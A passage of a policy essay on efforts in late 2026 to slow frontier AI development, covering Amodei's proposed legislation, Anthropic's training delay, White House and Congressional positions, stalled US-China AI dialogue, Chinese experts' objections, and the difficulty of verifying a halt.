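On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, calling for legislation that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and independent evaluators, and would let the authorities block development beyond certain limits. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human involvement. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, Amodei wants a period of 60 to 90 days in which an advanced model could not autonomously improve its abilities.

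Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule for itself, but with a wait of only 14 days. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require of everyone. The difference is a rare direct measure of how much competition limits a company's restraint, although Anthropic may also have chosen a short period because it was still testing the idea.

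Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It moved some developers to safety and security work and planned to transfer another 100 people. Six METR researchers have had access to its new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees.

Amodei called the delay very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. These estimates appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to his proposals and adds that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead.

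Anthropic had not stopped competing either. It released two new frontier models in November and began trading on the Nasdaq, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Before the listing, it had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down: its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

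Some critics suspect that rules on frontier AI would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, says that large companies would help write the rules and then shut others out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulator. These are reasonable worries about the design of a law, but they do not show that the companies' fears are insincere, since a company can profit from a rule and also believe it is necessary.

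Amodei does not want a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how people build it, and he rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his view that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A company that believes this about its own work has little reason to stop, but it has good reason to want less careful companies to slow down.

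### The American government

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make companies more careful, but a company that left would face no penalty from the others or the government.

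Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. He also told Fox News both he and Xi Jinping wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He could accept rules on the use of AI and still reject a limit on its development.

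Congress may become more willing to act. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. One Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. American legislation alone would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

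Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, conducted the poll. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. In 2023 about 60% backed the institute's call for a six-month pause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

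Agreeing with such a statement commits voters to nothing, however. They might answer differently if asked whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres, or whether America should stop while China continued. The American Enterprise Institute raised the second possibility in opposing the Future of Life Institute's proposal, warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a joint halt that both sides can verify.

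### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "AI Dialogue" and said it would take place in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

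Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, says that for such a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, which might include an AI agent breaking into another country's computers or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. These reporting rules could help with a later halt, because inspectors would also need companies to report what their systems do.

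The dialogue then seems to have stalled. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks in Shenzhen would cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. But in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, said the status of the dialogue was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen.

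The summit produced an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. Bessent announced it on television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both governments honour the understanding, they can keep building more powerful models.

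China's leaders often speak about human control of AI. Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These statements leave room for an agreement but don't commit China to any limit.

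Prominent Chinese experts were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong, where they rejected the calls from Amodei and Altman to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted to require companies to report incidents.

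Gao's exception covers much of what supporters of a halt fear. But the forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that even the developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. Gao has not proposed a limit on something inspectors can measure, such as compute, though he might accept one if he agreed with Xue.

American policy gives China another reason to keep going. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent wants American developers to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

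Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the two companies in their model pace themselves, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses to do safety research or wait for its rival. If governments behaved the same way, the United States might have to let China close the gap, which US chip controls aim to prevent. A treaty might avoid this by freezing both countries at their current levels, but China would then have to accept second place.

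Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks China and the United States may not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of their September summit. The superpowers cooperated on the nuclear treaty in worse times, but that treaty mainly restrained other countries. Trump and Xi would have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in the United States in December, a month before their trade truce expires, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026).

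### Accidents and delay

Accidents could make governments more willing to stop by raising their estimate of the danger. In August 2026 MIRI published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a framework for predicting whether an accident would motivate an effective response. The attack on Hugging Face gives some early evidence. Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, company leaders had called for a slower pace, and the United States and China had agreed to report incidents to each other, but no government or company had accepted a binding limit on training.

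A bigger accident might do more, but fear alone may not be enough to bring about a halt. In the worked example, a government that raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 12% would no longer gain by breaking a halt that its rival kept. But it would still have to be 73% sure that its rival would halt before doing so itself. Frightening accidents can make governments want an agreement within weeks, but they may need years to build the means of verifying one.

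Those means could also become less effective in the meantime, as chips spread and algorithms improve. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* that someone might release a model that can automate AI research. MIRI also describes research by Robi Rahman, who finds that less than $4 billion of hardware, split into many linked clusters that are each too small to trigger monitoring, could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. As evasion becomes easier, governments have less reason to trust each other's promises and need stronger evidence of danger before a halt is worth the risk.

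Barnett recommends that governments track chips, develop reliable ways to verify what the chips are doing, and make it easier for the United States and China to share information. Governments could do all this without agreeing to a halt or believing one is necessary. The US government already has a reason to track chips, because it is trying to keep the best ones out of China.
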